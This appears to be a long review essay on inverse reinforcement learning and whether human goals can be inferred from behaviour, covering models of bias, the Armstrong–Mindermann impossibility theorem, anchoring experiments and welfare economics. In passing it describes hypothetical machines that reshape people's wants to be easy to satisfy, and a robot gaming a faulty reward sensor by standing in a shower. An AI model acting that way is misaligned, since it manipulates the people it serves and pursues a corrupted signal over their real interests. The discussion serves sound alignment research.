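Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person's goals are often easier to infer than a rational person's, if the observer understands the bias. If Ana never made mistakes, she would drink coffee every morning whether she preferred it to tea by 0.5 or by 1, and an observer could not tell which. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, she picks tea on 27% of mornings in the first case and 12% in the second, so an observer can tell from her mistakes how strong her preference is. They proved that in some choices between two actions, a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many reward functions they have, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies it completely.

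The benefit depends on knowing the bias. If Ana has a preference of 0.5 and β = 2, she behaves exactly as she would with a preference of 1 and β = 1, so the observer must get β from a source other than this behaviour.

They then simulated a range of biases, each changing one part of the calculation of Q. Optimism inflates the probability of good outcomes, loss aversion makes losses count for more than gains, and short-sightedness cuts off or shrinks future rewards. In small random decision problems, every kind of bias they tried except their version of loss aversion could, at some strength, make inference *more* accurate than it was for a rational person, given enough data.

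A driving simulation shows why. A far-sighted driver merges between two cars whether or not they like to go fast. A short-sighted driver also merges, unless they care a lot about speed, in which case they drive off the road to overtake. A program was given the number of steps the driver looked ahead and had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. For a driver who looked seven steps ahead, it typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, which is no better than guessing. For a driver who looked only three steps ahead, the figure was 50%. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

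These results come from simulated people with one bias each. They show that error does not in itself prevent a program from inferring goals, which is an important part of the case for better psychology. But they also make an accurate model of error more important, because a program that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that made no inference at all.

### Inferring preferences from real choices

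Economists have been estimating preferences from real choices for half a century, and some of their models have passed demanding tests. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and used it to accurately predict the treatment's effect on the other group's behaviour. A model that only reproduced the control group's behaviour could not have done this. But most such models assume that people choose as well as they can, so their success is better evidence that preferences can be inferred from behaviour than that human error can be modelled.

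Some economists have included human error, in the form of present bias, in models of whether women go for mammograms, people claim welfare benefits, and households buy insecticide-treated bed nets. These models usually replace the hyperbolic curve with two numbers: an ordinary discount factor for each period of delay, and a present-bias factor that reduces the value of all future outcomes by the same further proportion. Abbring and Daljord, in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), note that tests on data often reject constant discounting in favour of present bias.

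To separate impatience from preferences, economists look for something that changes a person's future prospects but not the immediate appeal of their options. If people respond strongly to it, they must care about the future. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that two such sources of variation usually narrow the two discount factors down to a finite number of possible pairs, each with its own utility function. Their proof assumes that people foresee their own present bias. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, showed that for such people, in a model with a fixed end date, the way choices change over time can uniquely determine both factors and the utility function.

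In practice, the present-bias factor and the discount factor are hard to estimate separately. A present-bias factor of 0.70 with a discount factor of 0.99 makes tomorrow worth 0.693 of today, and so does a present-bias factor of 0.77 with a discount factor of 0.90. The two pairs differ only in how the person compares one future date with another, and ordinary data reveal little about this. Abbring and colleagues found that they could estimate the product of the two factors precisely, but not each factor. They suggest looking for people who deliberately restrict their own future choices, for example by locking away their savings, because someone who expects to be tempted has a reason to do this.

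The Google Maps route model is the largest practical success. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, trained it on trips recorded over two weeks. Its reward function has a separate parameter for every stretch of road. They compared it with a hand-tuned system that minimised travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A recommended route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, the share of correct routes for cars rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The relative gain for mopeds and scooters was 24%.

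The model also includes a little psychology, because it assumes that drivers weigh up all the possible routes for a limited number of steps and then take the best route from there. A ten-step limit gave more accurate routes than unlimited foresight, and training was 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in this mixed way. But this method beat the next-best form of IRL by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers, so nearly all of the improvement came from a richer reward function and a huge amount of data.

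That reward function also captures things other than preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program gave it a large positive reward. This was the right correction for a route planner, but it made up for an error in the map and did not show that drivers especially liked the road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after they filtered out poor routes, their program will have learned some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

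### How good the model has to be

The main objection to this programme is that no one has a complete list of human biases. People have a mixture of them, "some yet to be discovered", as Chan and colleagues put it, and the mixture varies from person to person. Alice may have put off her paper because she discounts the future, but she may also have thought it would take an hour, or feared it would be bad. Each explanation needs its own term in the model, and someone has to measure how strongly it applies to her. Rawat and Rust say there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

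Measuring biases is also difficult. Kim and colleagues note that estimates of traits such as impulsivity from laboratory tasks often change from one session to the next and correlate only weakly with questionnaires. Their own method had a similar problem on the motorway, where its estimates of how each person's foresight changed near another car agreed only weakly between training runs on the same data.

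The best reply is that a model of human error only needs to be good enough for the decision at hand. In the noise-free version of Alice's story, she works on the last day only if R / (1 + k) is greater than the cost of working, which is 1. R must therefore be greater than 1 whatever her discount rate is, so an assistant that has seen her finish one paper on the last day can conclude, without measuring k, that she cared about it. The conclusion would be the same if she had instead misjudged how long the work would take, and she would still welcome a reminder about the next paper.

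Simulations give this reply some support. Chan and colleagues had their program assume the right kind of human bias but the wrong strength, and in many cases it still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. It also did better when they described one form of short-sightedness with the formula for another. Researchers may therefore be able to leave out many details if they include the main biases and get their general form right. This leaves open how much damage the remaining errors can do and whether a machine could learn the biases from data.

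How accurate a model of human error must be depends on the decision. If the assistant were choosing between blocking Alice's social media for a week and warning her that papers take longer than she thinks, it would need to know which bias she had. An incomplete model can be good enough for route planning, because the options are few and a bad recommendation delays a driver by some minutes. It is riskier in ambitious value learning, because a machine would use one description of a person's values for decisions that nobody had listed in advance, and its designers could not know which biases were safe to leave out.

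## The view that behaviour cannot settle what a person wants

Nobody has a complete list of human biases to give a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot learn the biases from the same record as the goals without further assumptions. Like Christiano, they suppose that the observer already knows the person's complete policy. Even then, every possible reward function remains a candidate, including the exact opposite of the right one. They also argue that the usual remedy for having too many candidates, preferring the simplest, would probably give a wrong answer.

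### Planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R combined with a *planner* p, their name for the behaviour model. (Here p no longer stands for a transition probability.) The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, written p(R). It includes all of the person's skill, haste and bias. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with an observed policy if p(R) equals that policy. The observer has to choose among the compatible pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this *decomposing* the policy.

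Any reward function can be made to fit any policy, and the proof takes one line. Any reward function, even one in which Ana wants only to lose her keys, can be paired with a planner that returns her actual policy whatever reward function it receives. This pair predicts everything she does, so no observation can count against it. The choice of planner is almost as unrestricted, because a planner only has to return Ana's policy for at least one reward function.

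The planner in this proof is *degenerate*, meaning that it fits the policy trivially. Three degenerate pairs matter for the rest of the argument. The first pairs the planner that ignores its input with a reward of 0 for everything. The second pairs a *greedy* planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The third pairs an *anti-greedy* planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else.

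Suppose again that Ana makes coffee after more than five hours of sleep and tea after less. The table lists five compatible pairs, and the last two columns show what a robot would serve her if it maximised each reward function.

| What the planner does | Reward function | Robot serves when she is rested | Robot serves when she is tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better drink when rested, the wrong tin when tired | Coffee 1, tea 0 | Coffee | Coffee |
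| Follows the sleep rule, whatever the reward | Everything 0 | Either | Either |
| Takes the drink with the highest reward | 1 for the drink Ana takes, 0 for the other | Coffee | Tea |
| Takes the drink with the lowest reward | −1 for the drink Ana takes, 0 for the other | Tea | Coffee |
| Takes the worse drink when rested, the better one when tired | Coffee −1, tea 0 | Tea | Tea |

All five pairs predict Ana's behaviour perfectly, yet between them they recommend every possible way of serving her.

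The last row is the first row with both the planner and the reward function negated. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negated planner −p as the planner that treats any reward function R as p would treat −R. If −p receives −R, the two minus signs cancel and the result is p(R), the original policy. Negating both parts of any compatible pair therefore gives another compatible pair with the opposite goals.

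The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry. If Ana values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, with β = 2, she makes coffee on 88% of mornings. If she instead values coffee at −1, with β = −2, *worse* actions are exponentially more likely. The exponent for coffee is (−2) × (−1) = 2, the same as before, so she still makes coffee on 88% of mornings, although she hates it. An observer who knew that β was 2 became 98% sure after two cups that Ana liked coffee, but an observer who starts out thinking β = 2 and β = −2 equally likely will stay at 50% however many cups she makes.

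The symmetry also holds for longer plans. When the jar is empty, the Ana who likes coffee walks to the shop so that she can have coffee tomorrow, although she dislikes the walk, at −0.5. Her twin enjoys the walk, at +0.5, but hates coffee and always acts to bring about the worst result. She expects to choose badly again tomorrow, so with γ = 0.9, walking is worth 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 to her, while staying in for tea is worth 0. She takes the lower value and walks to the shop too.

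Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in IRL. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best action unchanged, so that ambiguity does no harm. Some ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But watching Ana in more environments doesn't help, because her twin would behave the same way in all of them.

The same ambiguity arises when something outside a person changes what they do. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider intervenes, and then presses another. Perhaps it still wants to press the first button and the intervention overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery would. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the intervention freed it from a tiresome obligation. Or perhaps the intervention changed its tastes. A machine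 that could intervene would need to know which explanation was true, but could not work this out even from the agent's complete policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that such a machine might have a motive to intervene. If it gave even a small probability to the theory that people really want whatever they pursue after the intervention, it could gain expected reward by giving them wants that were very easy to satisfy, as long as this sacrificed little by their old standards.

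### What a wrong guess could cost

When a machine acts on the wrong reward function, its *regret* is how much less reward its policy earns than the best available policy, according to the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a machine whose reward signal may be faulty. If any reward function could be the true one, the machine's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have, whatever policy it follows.

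The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and pairs each reward function R with its reverse, 1 − R. A policy that earns a total of G under R over t steps earns t − G under the reverse. If M and m are the most and the least that any policy could earn under R, the policy's regret under R is M − G. The best possible total under the reverse is t − m, so the policy's regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the greatest regret that any policy could have under R. Whatever the policy is, at least one of its two regrets must therefore be half of M − m or more.

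For example, suppose a robot makes Ana's drink on ten mornings, and either coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, or the other way round. If it serves coffee every day, its regret is 0 in one case and 10 in the other. If it serves five of each, its regret is 5 in both. No plan has a worst case below 5, which is half the maximum regret of 10. A robot that chose one compatible pair and maximised that pair's reward function would serve the same drink every day and risk a regret of 10.

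Everitt and colleagues illustrate the bound with a house robot that receives the maximum reward signal whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If the robot suspects a fault, it could bake cakes instead, but without more information it cannot tell whether the faulty reward is the one for showering or the one for baking.

More data of the same kind would not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof for any two possible worlds that would produce the same record but require different actions. A procedure that uses only the record must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

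These statements describe the worst case and apply only to an observer who rules nothing out. They do not show that a robot would probably do badly. Everitt and colleagues found their own result unsurprising, since it allows any connection between the signal and the truth. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) thought Armstrong and Mindermann had added little to that result, and advised them to further emphasise the part of their paper about simplicity.

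### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also have infinitely many theories that fit their data, and they normally prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Machine-learning programs do something similar when they penalise complicated hypotheses. One might hope that "Ana likes coffee and makes mistakes when she is tired" is simpler than the strange alternatives.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A million nines have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain more or less the whole string. An observer can turn complexity into probabilities by halving a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit in its program. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer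 then starts out about a thousand times less likely.

The degenerate pairs are all close to the minimum complexity. A program for one of them can start with the shortest program that outputs any pair compatible with Ana's policy, then apply that pair's planner to its reward function to produce the policy. A few more lines define a new planner that ignores its input and follows this policy, and set the reward to 0. These added lines are the same length whether the policy covers Ana's choice of drinks or a whole human life, so this degenerate pair exceeds the simplest compatible pair by at most a fixed number of bits. The greedy pair instead adds a short loop that takes the action with the highest reward and another that gives 1 to whatever the policy does. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs.

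The twin with opposite goals is simple for the same reason. Adding an instruction to negate both parts turns a program for the true pair into one for the twin, and the same instruction turns a program for the twin back into one for the true pair. The shortest programs for the two therefore differ in length by at most the length of that instruction.

However, twins that are close in length can still differ greatly in probability. If the instruction takes ten bits, the observer could start out a thousand times more confident in one twin than in the other, and the favoured twin might be the right one. The proof doesn't establish which twin is shorter, and since both predict the same behaviour, data will never change the ratio. The NIPS reviewer of an earlier version of the argument asked for an upper limit on such constants, because the results mean less if the constants are large.

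### What remains a conjecture

The argument so far does not rule out the possibility that the sensible pair is the simplest of all, in which case an observer who strictly followed Occam's razor would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is far from the simplest. They cannot prove this because by a sensible pair they mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and anyone who could define that precisely would have solved most of the problem.

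They give three reasons for the conjecture. One is that a sensible pair must contain a great deal of detail about bias. In an experiment on *anchoring*, people's willingness to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible pair would have to specify how large this effect is for each person in every situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail, because under them either all of a person's actions are mistakes or none are.

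Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. To write down one sensible pair, a programmer would have to decide whose judgement to use, and from what point in time. The third reason is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

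The first reason is weaker than it looks. A person's policy is enormously complicated, so the question is whether a sensible pair needs information that the shortest program for the *policy* does not already contain. If the brain worked by pursuing goals with certain faults, the shortest program for Ana's behaviour might do the same. The planner that ignores its reward would then have to include a copy of those goals and faults, plus some extra lines, so the sensible pair would be simpler. The long search for a rule is also weak evidence that the rule is complicated, since physicists took thousands of years to find laws that fit on a page.

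The disagreement about rationality is better evidence, because it suggests that a sensible pair depends on choices that the policy does not determine. Christiano's description of the brain also supports the conjecture. If behaviour comes from a tangle of processes, the shortest program for it is unlikely to have one part that stores goals and another that makes mistakes. The reviewer at first called the conjecture a strong and unjustified assumption, but was convinced by Armstrong and Mindermann's reply. It is probably true, although it has much less support than the theorem. If it is true, a sensible pair that took just one more kilobyte to specify than a degenerate one would start out less likely by a factor of 2 to the power of 8,000, and no evidence about behaviour could make up the difference.

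It is just as easy to invent silly theories that fit the data in physics, but there they need not cause practical problems. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could safely use this theory to build a satellite, because its predictions are always the same as general relativity's. Two theories of Ana's preferences can also make the same predictions, but a robot would serve her coffee if it acted on one and tea if it acted on the other. A reader of Armstrong's post gave a more alarming case. Someone who tried heroin would probably behave as though they wanted more, so a machine could conclude that people want heroin and that not having tried it is their mistake.

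### Four ways out

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair, which would make that pair the simplest by definition. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can carry out basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both. How to define a reasonable language is an old, unsolved problem. But a specially designed language would do little to help find the sensible pair, because its designer would have to know the pair already.

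A second suggestion is to count running time as well as length. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for every available action to find which one has a reward of 1. But the planner that ignores its reward runs the policy only once, so counting time doesn't exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way for the greedy planner to avoid the extra runs. If it has access to the source code of the reward function, it can detect that the code is just the policy in a wrapper, and run the policy directly. They suspect that similar tricks would work against other measures of complexity, but they have not proved it. Shah, who republished Armstrong's essay in his series, considers the result only suggestive for the penalties that machine-learning programs use in practice.

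Others have proposed requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated. This would rule out all three degenerate pairs, since each has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. But the complexity can be split between the two in any proportion. For example, the planner could ignore the reward on weekdays and be greedy at weekends, while the reward function could give 0 on weekdays and reward whatever Ana does at weekends. The proposal also doesn't rule out the twin with opposite goals, whose planner and reward function are almost exactly as complicated as the true ones.

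The remaining objection is that nobody believes anti-rational people exist. A commenter on Armstrong's essay pointed out that he had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to reject any reward function that favoured stabbing, and that a few more obvious constraints like it would remove most of the dangerous candidates. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but he thought so many others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, that anyone who tried to exclude them all would end up writing the right one by hand. He asked the commenter to spell out the constraints, and suspected that they would prove trickier as they became more explicit. The commenter then sketched a rule for scoring pairs against examples of what people do and do not do, and said he would try to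 patch it if it turned out to be wrong.

Another commenter, Veedrac, objected that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown only that simplicity cannot separate two *formulas*, not that it cannot separate a real person who competently seeks good outcomes from one who seeks bad outcomes and reliably fails. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a preference is an interpretation that others adopt for some purpose, not a fact about a person in the way that mass is. It feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret each other in much the same way. Veedrac answered that a thermometer maker can let higher numbers stand for hotter or for colder, and simplicity will not favour either scale, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, Veedrac argued, it could be a fact that Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of agony, because liking feels like something.

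The temperature analogy is a good reply to the claim that preferences are only an interpretation, but it does not refute the theorem. A robot that is given a column of numbers and told to maximise them still has to know which way the scale runs. If Veedrac is right, the direction depends on how people feel, and the robot would need more than a record of behaviour to learn about feelings.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

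Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a goal or a mistake, but not that it is hopeless. These assumptions let an observer choose between pairs with the same policy. Observation alone cannot supply them, because such pairs predict the same behaviour. Every method that infers goals from behaviour already contains at least one normative assumption. One example is the rule that β must be positive, which rules out the Ana who hates coffee. Another is the decision by Evans and colleagues to treat a person's values before discounting as their real preferences.

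An observer can learn more about an agent's goals by making stronger assumptions about how it behaves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero, they can in general work out only its favourite action in each state. If they assume that its choices follow the Boltzmann formula, they can estimate the whole reward function, with a limit on the error that depends on how often the agent visited each state.

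Armstrong explores some candidates in two essays. In the first, *Normative assumptions*, he considers the assumption that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. An observer who trusts these statements would conclude that the person prefers the sword. Yet this does not exclude the anti-rational theory, because the person might have wanted to lie about the sword and bungled the lie. Simplicity begins to favour the theory that the person is rational only when they also go to some trouble to get the sword, in many variations of the experiment. The assumption is also sometimes false. For example, people often tell a beloved aunt that they are delighted with a present when they aren't. An observer who needed a long list of such exceptions would lose most of the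 benefit of simplicity.

Another candidate is a list of things that ought not to affect a decision. The second essay, also titled *Normative assumptions*, compares three shoppers who offer more money for the same product. The first has heard a large random number, the second has received a compliment from the seller, and the third has received a compliment while the whole world is watching. Armstrong would call the first shopper's higher offer a bias, the third's perfectly rational, and the second's somewhere in between. All three behave the same way, so his judgments must come from a view about what people can reasonably care about. A reader added that even someone who loses money through a cycle of inconsistent trades might enjoy trading.

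Shah lists further options in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. A designer could specify a particular model of mistakes, look inside the brain to see how it plans, or assume that what people say and do should mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a version of the second option with two poker-playing algorithms. Trusting Ana's noon answer over her early-morning choice is also a normative assumption. If she says at noon that she always wants coffee, this assumption selects the first row of the table.

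Some designers make normative assumptions without noticing. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong imagines programmers at a social media company who want to filter out clickbait, roughly defined as posts that people click on but do not really want to see. They label examples, train a classifier and correct its errors. Each correction feels like fixing a bug, but it depends on the programmers' own view of what users really want. This works fairly well because people tend to make similar assumptions about each other. It is more likely to fail when the users differ from the programmers or the posts differ from the labelled examples.

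Nobody knows how many assumptions a machine would need. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong guesses that a few would be enough, though more than some optimists believe. In a July 2020 talk, he said that the first 2% of the work might be hard and the remaining 98% easy, because a machine with the right starting assumptions could use the whole of psychology to learn which patterns are biases. He has since suggested, in *Large language models can provide normative assumptions for…*, that language models could supply these assumptions because they have been trained on so much human writing. This would be consistent with the theorem, since the assumptions would come from people's judgements about each other, but an observer would still have to decide to trust those judgements.

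### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that facts about what *is* cannot establish what *ought* to be without a premise that already contains an "ought". In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, behaviour is the "is" and the person's reward function is the "ought".

The two arguments have the same structure, but the comparison treats two different steps as one. The first step, from "Ana makes coffee" to "Ana wants coffee", infers a claim about her mind from an observation. The second, from "Ana wants coffee" to "the robot ought to serve her coffee", infers a claim about what to do from a claim about her mind, and this is where Hume's argument clearly applies. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) is about the second step. A designer could justify it by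 adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values they observe in people, but the paper rejects this premise because people regularly do things that no machine should copy, such as cheating a little when they can.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's argument to the first step as well. Someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, going along with others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence what the AI does later. The paper concludes that more behavioural data cannot resolve this, because what people choose and what they ought to choose are logically distinct. But whether Ana misunderstood her options or was trying to impress someone is a question of fact. These cases are difficult because the evidence is incomplete, and evidence of another kind might settle them.

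Hume's argument fits the first step better when all the facts are known and people still disagree. Suppose neuroscientists could show exactly what happens in Ana's brain when she is tired, and that she wants tea at six and regrets it by noon. Calling the tea a mistake would then mean giving her regret at noon more authority than her desire at six, and a brain scan could not show whether that is right. The theorem does not show how often such cases arise, because it concerns only what an observer can infer from a policy.

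## The view that there may be no fixed goal to infer

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no one can identify a person's reward function from behaviour alone, but their proof leaves open whether the person has one. Christiano thought cognitive science might show that the question was not well defined. Some economists and philosophers go further and argue that people often have no settled preference until a situation forces them to choose. If they are right, there would sometimes be no goal to find, even for an observer with perfect data and a complete understanding of the brain.

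### Preferences that form when someone asks

The best-known evidence is the anchoring experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cited as an example of bias. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random draw could commit a student to buying one of the products on the basis of either answer.

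The table compares the average price offered by the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

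Students with the highest social security numbers offered more than three times as much for a keyboard as those with the lowest, though the number has nothing to do with the keyboard's value. Still, over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and a better wine above a worse one.

Ariely and colleagues explain the combination by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single price. Suppose a student whose number ends in 25 would accept anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Because $25 lies inside both ranges, her existing preferences don't determine her answer. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the average wine, she will then price the rare wine above $25, because she remembers her first answer and tries to be consistent with it. An IRL program could find a reward function that fitted her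 later choices well, but it could not detect from them that a random number had set the function's level.

To rule out the students' ignorance of the products as the explanation, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream and then name the smallest payment they would accept to hear more. Those who had first considered an offer of 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Both groups sensibly wanted more money for longer sounds. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds, although by then they knew what they were pricing.

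The effect doesn't depend on money either. In another experiment, people chose between listening to the scream and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would later put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes have no pre-existing sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

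Researchers disagree about how strong these effects are. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation with common market goods in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found "very weak anchoring effects", as Collins notes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. For lotteries they found none. Another team repeated the noise experiment and found that the first offer moved prices by fewer cents than in the original. But Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, pointed out that the effect of the sound's length had also shrunk, so the first offer's relative influence was comparable. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) found the effect on prices generally robust across procedures. In *Anchoring in Economics*, a review of 53 studies, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) describe the early evidence as strong and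 consistent and the later evidence as weaker and less consistent. The effect is probably real, but the threefold difference for keyboards comes from comparing two groups of about eleven students, so it is a poor guide to the effect's usual size.

### The inner rational agent

Economists who accept that people make errors often try to work out what a person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this procedure relies on an implausible picture of the mind. The procedure treats each person as a perfectly coherent chooser, the inner rational agent, inside a psychological shell that distorts what the chooser wants. A machine relies on much the same picture when it infers a reward function and a model of the person's mistakes, then discards the mistakes and maximises the reward.

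One of their examples is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and then named a selling price valued it at $7.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. But an observer can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. A model of loss aversion can predict both figures without showing which one is the mug's worth to the student.

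Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. They give him unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if nothing in him fixes how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth, he cannot settle the choice by reasoning. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error by taking it. He could adopt a fixed ranking of cake and fruit to be consistent, but he would have to make it up, and nobody could discover it by studying Joe.

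They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest, though it is safe to assume they would rather pay less. If Ana is tired and picks up the tea tin thinking it contains coffee, she makes the same kind of mistake. But if she knows what is in the tin and feels like tea, her choice may not violate any hidden preference.

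One reply is that preference purification does not need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. Purified preferences could then be the ones a person ought to have, even if no part of the person has them yet.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have exact and consistent preferences, but argues that an observer may be unable to say what those preferences are. Her example is a choice between a small flat with a short commute and a large one, close to nature, with a long commute. Someone may want space, greenery and a short commute without having a settled rate at which to trade one for another. Consistency requires them to settle on a rate, but many rates would be consistent. Until they choose one, there may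 be no fact about which flat is better by their own standards.

For the woman choosing between flats in Thoma's example, there is a range of sizes over which her desires do not determine whether she should prefer one flat or be indifferent. This is different from simply being indifferent, since then making one flat slightly larger would be enough to make her prefer it. A program that models her with a single reward function has to set an exact size at which her preference changes, and any size it set within that range would have no basis in her desires.

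### Welfare economics without hidden goals

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) tries to judge what is better for a person without assuming any goal behind their choices. It separates what a person chooses from the circumstances of choosing, such as the time of day, the layout of the counter or a random number mentioned beforehand. An option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances.

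Suppose a shopper would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. Buying it for $10 is unambiguously better for her than going without, and going without is unambiguously better than paying $70. Between $16 and $56, her choice depends on the number, so the method can't rank the two options. If the number influenced her less, this range would be narrower, and if it had no influence, the method would give the same results as ordinary economics.

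Even when someone's choices are inconsistent, this relation never runs in a circle. Suppose a person unambiguously chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. If all three were on offer, a would rule out b, b would rule out c, and c would rule out a, leaving nothing to choose. But people do choose something (Bernheim and Rangel count "none of these" as an option if it is available), so there can be no such circle. A planner with any finite number of options can therefore always find at least one that no other option beats.

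The drawback of this caution is that the method never overrules a choice it counts as evidence. If Bob smokes in every circumstance, cigarettes are better for him by definition. A machine that followed this rule could not correct a mistake that someone made consistently, which is why Christiano wanted a model of mistakes.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard some choices, such as those a person makes while unable to process the relevant information, but the analyst has to decide which ones. When someone plans one thing and does another, some people would trust the plan because temptation had not yet distorted it, while others would trust the later choice because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel accept that patterns of choice cannot resolve this disagreement, so an analyst who wants to settle it has to make a normative assumption.

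### Interpreting a whole person

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how anyone could understand a complete stranger. Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) considers an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. What the speaker says depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter has to work out the two together. Davidson's solution was a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. David Lewis's paper of the same name (1974) extends the problem to desires. Lewis asks how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. The answer should give Karl the beliefs and desires that make sense for someone with his life history and that make his actions reasonable.

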